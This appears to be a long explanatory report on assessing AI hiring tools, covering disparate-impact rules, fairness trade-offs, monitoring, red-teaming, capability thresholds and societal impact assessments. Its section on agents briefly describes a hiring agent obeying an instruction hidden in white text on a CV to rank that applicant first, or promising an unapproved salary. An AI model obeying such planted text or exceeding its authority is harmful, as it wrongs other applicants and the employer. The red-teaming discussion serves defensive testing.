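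The guidelines present four-fifths as a rule of thumb and allow for exceptions in both directions. If a tool selects 9 of 20 applicants from one group and 6 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,500 of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.9, well above four-fifths, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance and 500 people may have lost an interview. The guidelines also cover only race, sex and ethnic group, so a tool can satisfy them while excluding older or disabled applicants.

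The rule may soon cease to be federal guidance. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported in July that the regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

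Withdrawing the guidelines would not change the law. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 includes liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, points out that the Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind federal courts and that applicants can still sue. New York and New Jersey recently expanded their own disparate-impact rules, and New York City's hiring-audit law also relies on impact ratios.

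An employer could therefore keep 0.8 as its own pass mark whatever the EEOC does. The number has no deep justification, but no one can accuse a manager who adopts it of inventing a threshold to suit the tool.

### A tool that passes one test and fails another

Suppose the employer tries the tool on 400 old applications, 200 from group A and 200 from group B. Experienced recruiters had already assessed these applications without the tool, and had judged 100 applicants in group A and 50 in group B to be qualified. In both groups, the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

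| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected | 80 | 40 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 15 |
| All selected | 90 (45%) | 55 (27.5%) |
| Precision | 89% | 73% |

The error rates are identical for both groups, so the tool is fair by that measure. But the impact ratio is 27.5 ÷ 45, or 0.61, which is well below the four-fifths threshold. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the selection rates, which is about 3.6 times its standard error. Precision also differs, with about one in nine of the people selected from group A unqualified, compared with more than one in four from group B.

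The vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, while a lawyer for the rejected applicants could truthfully tell a court that people in group B were only 61% as likely to be selected. An employer that had not chosen its measure in advance could quote whichever figure it preferred.

Making the tool more accurate could worsen its impact ratio. A perfect tool would select all 100 qualified people in group A, all 50 in group B and nobody else, so its ratio would be 0.5, which is worse than before.

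### Why no technical fix removes the choice

The conflict follows from simple algebra. For either group, let *p* be the share of applicants who are qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. Then:

selection rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the difference between their selection rates is:

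(*p*A − *p*B)(*t* − *f*) = (0.5 − 0.25)(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.175

This is the gap between 45% and 27.5%. It disappears only if the two groups have the same share of qualified applicants, or if *t* equals *f*. In the second case, the tool selects qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, so it is no better than drawing lots.

Precision runs into a similar problem. The odds that a selected applicant is qualified are:

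(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (*t* ÷ *f*)

The first factor is 1 in group A and one-third in group B, and the second is 8 in both, so the odds are 8 to 1 in group A and 8 to 3 in group B. With equal error rates, precision can match only if the groups have the same share of qualified people or the tool never selects anyone unqualified.

When two groups differ in their share of qualified people, a tool that selects some qualified and some unqualified people from each cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across the groups. Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. It applies equally to human recruiters, although their error rates are rarely calculated.

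The tool can have equal selection rates and equal precision for both groups, but its error rates would then differ. It would have to select as many qualified people from group B as from group A. Since group A has twice as many qualified people, each of them would be half as likely to be selected as a qualified person in group B.

Retraining the tool or adjusting its scores can shrink these differences or move them from one measure to another. It cannot eliminate them all, so somebody has to decide which difference matters most. That decision depends partly on why group B has fewer qualified applicants. If the employer advertises mainly in places where group B's best candidates don't look, it can advertise more widely and leave the tool unchanged.

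The recruiters' judgements could also be wrong. Suppose they had overlooked 20 suitable people in group B, and the tool, having learned from similar judgements, selected only 2 of them. Group B would then have had 70 qualified applicants, of whom the tool selected 42, or 60% rather than 80%, so the error rates would only have appeared equal. Before relying on error rates, the employer should therefore have a sample of the old applications reassessed by people who can't see the original verdicts or the applicants' groups.

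### Choosing a control

A control is a specific measure that lowers a risk. The table below compares the original tool with possible controls, using invented but plausible results for the same 400 applications.

| Option | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | Qualified people missed | Unqualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 90 | 55 | 0.61 | 30 | 25 |
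| More accurate tool | 96 | 54 | 0.56 | 15 | 15 |
| Lower cut-off for group B only | 90 | 72 | 0.80 | 25 | 37 |
| Lower cut-off for everyone | 138 | 111 | 0.80 | 6 | 105 |

An employer that looked only at the impact ratio would reject the more accurate tool, which has the lowest ratio, even though it misses half as many good candidates as the original and wastes less of the recruiters' time.

The simplest way to reduce disparate impact is to lower the cut-off for group B alone. This meets the four-fifths rule, but it adds 17 applicants to the shortlist and makes the error rates unequal. The tool now selects 90% of qualified people in group B and 80% in group A. If the groups are races or sexes, this change is probably also illegal in the United States, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which confirmed liability for disparate impact, forbids different cut-off scores for them on employment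 tests.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone treats all applicants by the same rule and misses very few qualified people. However, recruiters would have 249 shortlisted applications to consider instead of 145, and most of the additional ones would come from unqualified people. An employer that bought the tool to save time might reasonably question whether it still needs the tool.

A better control may exist if the tool penalises something that has little to do with the job. If it deducts points for employment gaps, for example, and those gaps are more common in group B but don't predict performance, removing the deduction could help group B without making the scores less useful. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers should look for such alternatives whenever they study a procedure's validity. The employer will need the vendor's help to find such a deduction.

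The employer should also test the shortlist separately from the final hires. Under the guidelines, federal agencies will usually not examine the parts of a selection process if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. Recruiters might interview so many people from group B that the hiring figures even out, but that would not help qualified people whom the tool had already excluded.

### Accepting or refusing what remains

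Every option in the table leaves some risk, and NIST lists four responses to risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The employer could avoid the tool's risk by not using it, and NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives without AI. But recruiters working without the tool make mistakes too, so the employer should compare their error rates with the tool's before assuming that they are the safer choice.

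Employers usually transfer the risk through a contract in which the vendor agrees to cover their legal costs. This protects the employer's money but does not make a wrongful rejection less likely, and it may not keep the employer out of court. Cara Crotty, an employment lawyer quoted by SHRM, says plaintiffs will generally focus on the employer that used the tool, though Derek Mobley chose to sue the vendor.

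Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. NIST defines it as the sum of all unmitigated risks and asks organisations to document it for "downstream acquirers" and "end users". In the hiring example, the acquirer is the employer and the end user is the recruiter. An employer that followed this item literally could therefore leave out the applicant, who has the most to lose, although other parts of the framework refer to affected communities.

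A useful record would be specific enough for someone to disagree with it. If the employer lowered the cut-off for everyone, an executive might sign a statement that the tool still misses 4% of qualified applicants, that recruiters must consider about 70% more applications, and that the impact ratio is barely above the 0.8 threshold. Nearly half of future batches of this size would fall below that threshold by chance alone, so the statement should include what the employer will do when that happens.

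The executive must also be free to refuse. Someone whose bonus depends on introducing the tool is a poor choice, and so is anyone who receives the test results only a day before the launch.

### Monitoring and the missing logs

After release, the people who apply may start to differ from those in the tests, a change in the data that engineers call "drift". Drift can be hard to notice because the software keeps running normally while its recommendations get worse.

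*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how engineers build responsible-AI principles into working systems. The studies describe monitors that detect drift, tamper-evident records of which data and code produced a model, and automatic gates that block the release of any new version that lacks the required evidence. Such a gate could block any update to the hiring tool that lacks fresh test results for each group.

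Some of these controls work quickly. One system for detecting phishing identified drift within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second. But many of the studies only propose a design or test a prototype, and few track a control in long-term use in a real organisation. The literature therefore shows that engineers can build these controls, but it offers much less evidence on whether the controls prevent harm.

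The choice of studies was also partly subjective. The reviewers decided independently which full papers to include, then settled conflicts by discussion. Their initial agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another team might have selected a noticeably different set of 44 studies.

Nirujan and colleagues describe several reasons monitoring fails in practice. Badly tuned systems raise so many alarms that people ignore them or switch them off. An alarm may show that the data has changed but not whether the cause is a software fault or a real change in who is applying. Documentation written by hand soon stops matching the system.

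Feedback on a system's predictions can be slow or impossible to get. In hospitals, a correct warning may lead doctors to prevent the event that would have confirmed it. An employer doesn't see how the people it rejects would have performed, but it could have recruiters assess a random sample of low-scoring applications each month without seeing the scores.

All of this depends on keeping the right records. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The projects all showed some concern for responsible AI in their code or discussions. The researchers sampled 340 of the 2,937 relevant lines of code that write something to a log, and sorted them by what they recorded:

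| What the line recorded | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, mostly general or debugging messages | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

They classed none of the lines as recording a measure of fairness, privacy or explainability. Yet 14 of the projects used fairness software to calculate such measures, apparently without keeping the results in a form that an auditor could check later.

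Nirujan and colleagues rely on this one study for their conclusion that responsible-AI logs are rare, but it examined open-source code, not systems in use at companies. A bank, for example, might keep its fairness results in a database that never appears on GitHub. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, but only 22 replied, a response rate of 0.8%. One of them wrote that logging did not support responsible AI at all "because the top-down commitment is missing".

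The study's ranking of explainability, privacy and fairness also depends on whether it counts projects or calls to responsible-AI software. By project, explainability came first with 47, followed by privacy with 26 and fairness with 14. By calls, privacy accounted for 89% of the total and fairness for only 2%. A few projects that call privacy functions thousands of times could account for most of the difference, so the share of calls may overstate the priority given to privacy.

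For the hiring tool, a log entry should contain the tool's version, the score, the cut-off, the recommendation and what the recruiter did. The employer also needs to record each applicant's demographic group, preferably in a separate file that recruiters cannot open. Without this information nobody can calculate an impact ratio, a problem the plaintiffs in the Workday case already have with age. Under the EEOC guidelines, if such records are missing and a group is underrepresented in the job, federal agencies may infer that the selection process had an adverse impact.

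### When one aim harms another

An employer that records applicants' race to test for fairness holds more sensitive data about them, which puts their privacy at greater risk. Stanford HAI describes recent experiments that measured such conflicts between the aims of responsible AI.

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers on four sets of face photographs and tried to improve one quality at a time. For privacy they used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to make it harder to tell whether a particular person's data was included. It improved privacy on all four sets but made the models less fair, less explainable and less accurate, with accuracy falling by as much as 33 percentage points in some configurations. Methods meant to improve fairness worked only on the set with the greatest demographic imbalance, and they reduced explainability and robustness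 on all four.

The noise tends to do most damage where data is scarce. For example, an error of 5 changes a count of 500 by 1%, but a count of 20 by 25%. Wasif and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when several hospitals trained a shared model to recognise Alzheimer's disease from brain scans without exchanging the scans. Stronger privacy protection lowered the model's accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, and at hospitals with less data, missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. An employer with few foreign-trained applicants should expect a similar problem if its vendor adds noise to protect their data.

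Cecchini and colleagues (2024) compared 11 language models on robustness, accuracy and avoidance of toxic output. GPT-4 scored highest for robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67). Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output (0.98), while Mistral 7B, one of the more robust models, scored only 0.39 on that measure. These models are now old, and the comparison shows only that different models have different strengths, which could reflect their developers' priorities. To show that improving robustness makes a model more toxic, researchers would have to make a single model more robust and retest it for toxic output.

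Stanford HAI concludes that improving performance on one aim tends to reduce performance on another. The experiments support treating this as a risk but not as a certainty. To make their models robust, Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained them on more varied versions of the images. This also improved explainability and accuracy, with only minor losses in privacy and fairness. In the hospital study, methods that used encryption instead of noise kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power.

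That makes these conflicts different from the one between fairness measures, which follows mathematically from differences between groups and can't be removed by a new method. Better methods or more money may reduce how much performance a system loses by protecting privacy. An employer whose vendor blames a trade-off for poor results should ask which other methods the vendor tried and what they would cost.

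### Systems whose uses nobody can list

The steps so far assume that someone knows what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't, because the same model might summarise contracts, write software or advise someone who is ill. AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, add uncertainty because they choose many of the intermediate steps themselves.

Suppose the vendor replaces its scoring tool with an agent built on a general-purpose model. The agent reads applications, looks up employers it doesn't recognise, writes to applicants and arranges interviews. The employer can still test its shortlists for fairness, but the agent could also promise an applicant a salary that nobody approved, or obey an instruction hidden in white text on a CV telling it to rank that applicant first.

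#### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. With a system that ranks CVs, they might hide instructions in hundreds of CVs and see whether any of them change the ranking. Such attacks find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. On one benchmark Stanford HAI describes, nearly every model's safety score dropped when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a series of failures proves much less. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the *r* for which:

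(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if 500 applicants a year tried the same trick, five might succeed. The estimate covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried, and a determined applicant may think of something else.

Testers often use another AI model to judge thousands of outputs, and the judge can be unreliable too. Nirujan and colleagues cite research in which a model's verdict changed when the researchers rearranged equivalent material. The employer would then see a different test result even though its agent had not changed. The employer should record which version of the judge it used and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

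#### Staged release and limits on use

A staged release exposes a few people to the system first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The employer might start with one type of job, have recruiters reread every application, and extend the agent to other jobs after three months. This limits the harm from problems that nobody predicted, if someone is looking for them. But small stages miss rare problems. If the agent seriously mistreats one applicant in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that a trial with 200 applicants will not include a single case.

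Limits on use reduce what can go wrong. The employer could let the agent draft rejection letters but not send them, and stop it from searching applicants' social media. Kowald and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who can intervene in individual decisions, from a human on the loop, who mainly monitors the system. Agents give organisations a reason to choose the second arrangement, because an agent saves little time if a person must approve every step. The employer might require human approval for steps it cannot undo, such as a rejection, and let the agent arrange interviews by itself.

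Limits like these also make the earlier steps possible again, because the employer can list and test the few uses it permits, whereas the developer cannot list every use of its model.

#### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced models need another approach for severe harms, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon. They cannot wait to measure how often such a harm occurs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore published frameworks, which they have since revised, that tie stronger safeguards to what a model is able to do. The details differ, but the basic procedure is similar:

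1. The developer describes a dangerous capability, for example giving substantial help with a biological weapon to someone who has only basic scientific training.
2. It decides which safeguards a model with that capability would need, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model.
3. It tests new models for the capability, ideally with a safety margin, because a model may improve between tests or do better with additional tools.
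4. If a model reaches the threshold, or the tests cannot rule it out, the developer puts the safeguards in place before release or holds the model back.

Anthropic used the precautionary part of this procedure in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

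Like the employer's pass mark for fairness, a capability threshold commits an organisation to a response before it knows the result. The threshold is much harder to apply, because the employer can count selected applicants, whereas a developer has to infer from indirect tests how much a model would help an attacker. Testers who give up too early will underestimate what the model can do. The company that wants to release the model usually also writes the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, so, like the employer, it needs someone with the authority to refuse.

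These frameworks deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so a model can fall below every threshold and still rank job applicants unfairly. A vendor that builds its hiring agent on such a model cannot rely on the developer's safety tests to cover the employer's applicants. The vendor has to test the agent for hiring, and the employer has to test it again on its own vacancies.

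## Assessing societal impact

A system's societal impact is the difference it makes to people's lives, including the lives of people who never use it. An employer that tests its hiring tool on every vacancy can learn how often the tool is right about applicants, but may still not know whether it benefits society. Whether a system's impact is positive depends on which effects one counts.

### Four meanings of a positive impact

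An organisation that promises a positive impact could mean any of these:

- benefit to users: the people who use the system are better off
- net benefit: the gains to everyone affected add up to more than the losses
- fair distribution: the gains and losses fall on people in an acceptable way, for example without making a disadvantaged group worse off
- respect for rights: the system violates nobody's rights, however much good it does in total

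Suppose someone could measure gains and losses in points on a single scale, and found that the hiring tool had these effects on a batch of 300 applicants:

| Who | Number | Average change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and recruiters | – | – | +50 |
| Applicants who trained in the country | 240 | +0.25 | +60 |
| Applicants who trained abroad | 60 | −1 | −60 |

The employer gains because its recruiters save time. The number of interviews stays the same, so the tool only moves some of them from people who trained abroad to people who didn't. It benefits its users and has a net benefit of 50 points. But its distribution will look unfair to anyone who thinks losses matter more when they fall on people who already struggle to find work. Counting those losses double turns the total negative:

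50 + 60 − (2 × 60) = −10

The table cannot show whether the tool respects rights. If no recruiter looks at the low-scoring applications, the employer may breach the right to human intervention under EU privacy law, and saving more time would not excuse the breach.

An hour of a recruiter's time and a lost interview have no common scale, so somebody has to decide whether to give one twice the weight of the other. An employer can avoid false precision by reporting the effects on each group separately and stating which kind of benefit it claims.

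### When many employers share one tool

A person whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but if the next ten employers use the same tool, they may all make the same mistake. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it an algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) describes the extreme result, in which every company interviews the same candidates and no company interviews the others. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) compares a shared tool to a bottleneck, because people who fail to get past it lose many opportunities at once.

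*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that has job applicants play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

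Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation at all. As a rough guide, if each model rejected half of its applicants and the decisions were independent, the figure would be:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The researchers made this comparison more carefully, using each position's actual rejection rate. For every number of applications, they found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than would be expected if the rejections were independent. Some employers shared an identical model, but that affected few people. The more common cause was probably that different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

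This doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections. Ten independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how suitable anyone was. They point to an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and the repeated rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed those applications to be about equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would make independent recruiters agree. The pymetrics records therefore show that some people were rejected everywhere, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes.

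Software can assess the same applicants for hundreds of jobs, a check that would be impossible with human recruiters. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants who received results would have been recommended by at least 52 models. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also limited the simulation to positions connected through shared applicants. People then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

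#### What the average hides

The same records show how a vendor's overall figures can mislead an employer. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

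Pooling data across models can hide such differences because they cancel out. Suppose one model selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, another does the reverse, and equal numbers from each group apply to both. Each model has an impact ratio of 0.67, but together they select half of each group, so the pooled ratio is 1. Official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to let vendors pool their clients' data like this. Employers therefore have another reason to test the tool on their own vacancies, although those results may also be incomplete if applicants don't report their race. Only 40% of the pymetrics applicants had done so.

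#### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared tool can change who gets them but not how many people are left without work. Raghavan had helped introduce the worry about monoculture five years earlier.

Suppose two firms, one after the other, each hire one of three candidates, and nobody knows in advance how the algorithms will rank them. If the firms share an algorithm, the first hires the top-ranked candidate and the second hires the next, so only the candidate ranked last goes without a job. Any given candidate is last in two of the six possible rankings. If the firms use separate algorithms, any given candidate goes without a job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one-third either way.

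The argument is right about the number of people excluded, but exclusion could still become less evenly distributed if the same people lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Both are possible, so the question needs evidence from real careers. Their main model also assumes that algorithms make every hiring decision. In ordinary screening, an applicant below the cut-off may never reach a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan think a human reading is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, but it may be the only chance of getting the job for an applicant whose foreign degree the tool misread.

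They find an objection about information more convincing. Separate tools make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one tool underrates has a chance with another. A single tool may also keep choosing familiar kinds of candidate, leaving no data on how others would have performed. In a model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan, two firms can each do best by choosing a more accurate shared algorithm, yet hire worse people on average than if both had kept their own less accurate ones. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, though it is unclear whether that is practical. An employer could therefore be correct in assessing its own tool favourably even if the effect across all employers was negative.

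### Assessing a system before people use it

An impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect and how. Most assessments begin with a questionnaire, because a system has no effects to measure before its release.

#### Canada's scores and levels

Canada has required federal agencies to assess their automated decision systems since April 2019, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions cover the project, system, algorithm, decision, data and likely effects on people, including whether those effects are reversible. They are worth up to 169 points in total, and the mitigation questions are worth up to 77.

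The score follows a simple rule:

- if the mitigation points come to less than 80% of their maximum, the score equals the risk points
- if they come to 80% or more, the score is the risk points minus 15%

The system's score, as a percentage of the maximum, places it in Level I (up to 25%), II (26–50%), III (51–75%) or IV (76–100%). The level determines which safeguards the department must apply, such as the type of peer review and the degree of human involvement in decisions. Some duties apply at every level, including monitoring and providing a way for people to challenge decisions.

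The questionnaire has an open licence, so the employer could try it on the hiring tool. Suppose the tool gets 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays at Level III. With 62 (81%), its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. This gives anyone who wants fewer duties a strong reason to find one more mitigation point.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never checked whether its system works worse for disabled people could therefore get a lower risk score than one that checked and found a problem. The questionnaire also covers expected benefits but doesn't weigh them against the harms, so a low score means that little is at stake, not that the system does good.

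Canadian government departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they begin designing a system and again before launch. They publish the final results, so that outsiders can dispute the answers, and update them when the system changes. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps organise employment-insurance work give it a score of 30 and put it in Level I. Officials used an older version of the tool, under which Level I required no peer review, notice or gender-based analysis.

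#### Ethics and human rights

UNESCO wrote its *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) mainly for officials who buy AI systems. The officials first consider whether AI is a suitable solution at all. They describe the problem, confirm that the system is not for social scoring or mass surveillance, assign responsibilities and plan how to involve the people affected. Then, for each of UNESCO's principles, they record the safeguards in place and the likely benefits and harms.

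The assessment produces a written record of gaps, which can help a buyer choose a supplier or write the contract. An employer could send the fairness questions to competing vendors and exclude any that left them blank. UNESCO wants buyers to repeat the assessment at intervals after release and encourages governments to publish it. But it lets buyers decide how much detail to include, so a team in a hurry can finish the form without learning much.

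A human-rights impact assessment starts by identifying whose rights the system could harm. The assessors talk to those people or their representatives, then rank the harms by how grave they are, how many people they affect and whether they are reversible. The organisation must prevent or remedy the harms, or give up the use that causes them. It can't offset a violation of one person's rights with a benefit to someone else.

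The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, providers of public services, and organisations that use certain credit-scoring and insurance systems, according to Agent Liability's *Interactive tools for EU AI Act compliance* (2026). The requirement does not cover ordinary private employers, although the Act treats their hiring tools as high-risk. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the law that postponed the Act's high-risk duties also gives organisations more leeway over these assessments.

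### What studies of real use add

Assessments made before release are predictions, and researchers can check them against records of real use. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of how people use their chatbots. In these studies, software sorts a large sample of conversations by topic or task to estimate how much use goes to programming, writing, health questions and other purposes. Developers can use these estimates to decide which risks to test next, and governments can use them to see which kinds of work people are handing to AI.

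These studies describe use more than impact. They can estimate how many people ask for help with a job application, but not how many of them get the job, or who loses it to them. The data leave out people who are affected by a system but do not use it. The company also chooses what to publish. The pymetrics records similarly contain the recommendations but not the employers' final decisions.

#### A world without the system

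An impact is a difference between what happened and what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. A staged rollout offers a substitute. Suppose the employer has 40 branches and introduces the tool in 20 of them, chosen at random. Beforehand, 18% of new staff in both groups left within six months. A year later the figure is 12% in the branches with the tool and 13% in the others. The estimated effect is:

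(18 − 12) − (18 − 13) = 1 percentage point

Without the other 20 branches to compare against, the employer would have credited the tool with a six-point improvement, though most of that improvement occurred at every branch. The employer would need roughly 17,000 new staff in each group to detect a one-point difference reliably, so most employers could detect only large effects.

Even a perfect trial of a hiring tool inside one company cannot measure the tool's effects outside it. If the tool helps this employer hire better people, other employers may lose those people, in which case society gains less than the employer does. To measure those effects, a vendor could introduce its tool in some towns before others and follow everyone there who was looking for work. That would be expensive, and the vendor would have little reason to pay for it.

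#### Effects that no single organisation sees

Someone who stays unemployed for two years after 30 rejections has been seriously harmed, but each of the 30 employers sees only one rejection. The government cannot see the pattern in the data that large US employers send it, because the data is anonymous and covers employees, not applicants. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies track the length of job searches in national surveys and use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which can be used to follow one person across many employers.

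The researchers also want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to such data. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Pymetrics agreed not to edit or veto the researchers' work, but it shared the data voluntarily. They worry, realistically, that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same, which is a good argument for making access compulsory.

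### When the assessor has an interest in the result

The people who know most about a system usually want it to succeed. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", both positive and negative, which tested how frankly researchers would describe the possible harms of their own work. Official guidance was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

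*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Half were no longer than 138 words, and about 10% of papers in effect opted out, some with only the words "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for synonyms of "negative". Counting words is a crude measure of candour, but one would expect people to lean towards the positive when describing their own work.

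The statements had limited consequences. Conference organisers did not reject papers for the statement alone, though reviewers could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that of 13 papers sent to ethics advisers, four were rejected and seven had to change their statement or remove problematic data. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors indicate whether they discussed potential negative impacts. ICML, another large conference, still uses impact statements.

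In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that AI developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly independent. They looked for reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly).

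Developers averaged 0.77 and independent evaluators 2.64 on a score that measures how much detail a report gives, not the quality of the evaluation. The method exaggerates this gap. The researchers searched for independent studies on each subject, so the studies they found nearly always covered it, whereas a developer scored 0 for every subject it left out. The zeros are still useful because they show what developers leave out. Only 8% of their release reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

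Reporting on environmental costs fell from an average score of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released three years later. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject". Reporting on bias declined too, but its score rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the last quarter of the study, so the decline is less certain. Another developer said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or regulation requires them.

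Independent evaluators can supply some of the information that developers leave out. They can test a model for bias by using it, but they cannot learn from its answers how much electricity its training consumed or what its moderators earned. Reuel and colleagues therefore recommend both funding for outside evaluators and rules that make developers disclose what only they know. The researchers deliberately excluded effects that depend on how an organisation uses a model, such as effects on inequality, so even a model with full marks on all seven subjects could be part of a hiring tool that treats applicants badly.

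### People whom nobody consulted

An assessor who never speaks to applicants may overlook harms that applicants could name. Someone who uses a screen reader would notice that a timed online game measures something other than their ability. UNESCO's assessment asks buyers to plan for such conversations, and Canada's gives points for them. But consultation accounts for only 10 of Canada's 77 mitigation points. A department could score nothing for consultation and still reach 87% with full marks elsewhere, which is enough for the 15% reduction.

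Companies rarely report assessments that focus on the people affected by their AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies, most of them large. A language model extracted explicit statements from their public documents, analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct the results. About 72% reported no impact assessment of their AI. Data-protection assessments were the most common, at 18%, while 7% reported a human-rights assessment and 5% an ethical one.

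The figures on workers are similar. Only 14% of the companies showed that they had policies to reduce AI's negative effects on workers, and 31% reported any AI training. Just 2.3% showed that employees had a way to complain about AI, and about a quarter of those pointed to a general whistleblowing channel. Among the 1,279 Asian companies, 7% disclosed safeguards for workers, according to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*.

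These figures cover only the policies that companies disclose. Some companies may have policies they do not publish, so the true shares are probably higher, though public documents do not show by how much. The gap matters most for the 447 companies that said they use AI in human resources. Only 7.4% of them, about 33 companies, said they consult staff responsible for diversity and inclusion on AI projects.

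Some companies involve the people affected. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026) describes a retraining programme that the chemical company BASF agreed with its works councils, and an Indigenous council that advises the Canadian telecoms company TELUS on AI ethics. Works councils often have legal rights, while a company can usually ignore an advisory panel.

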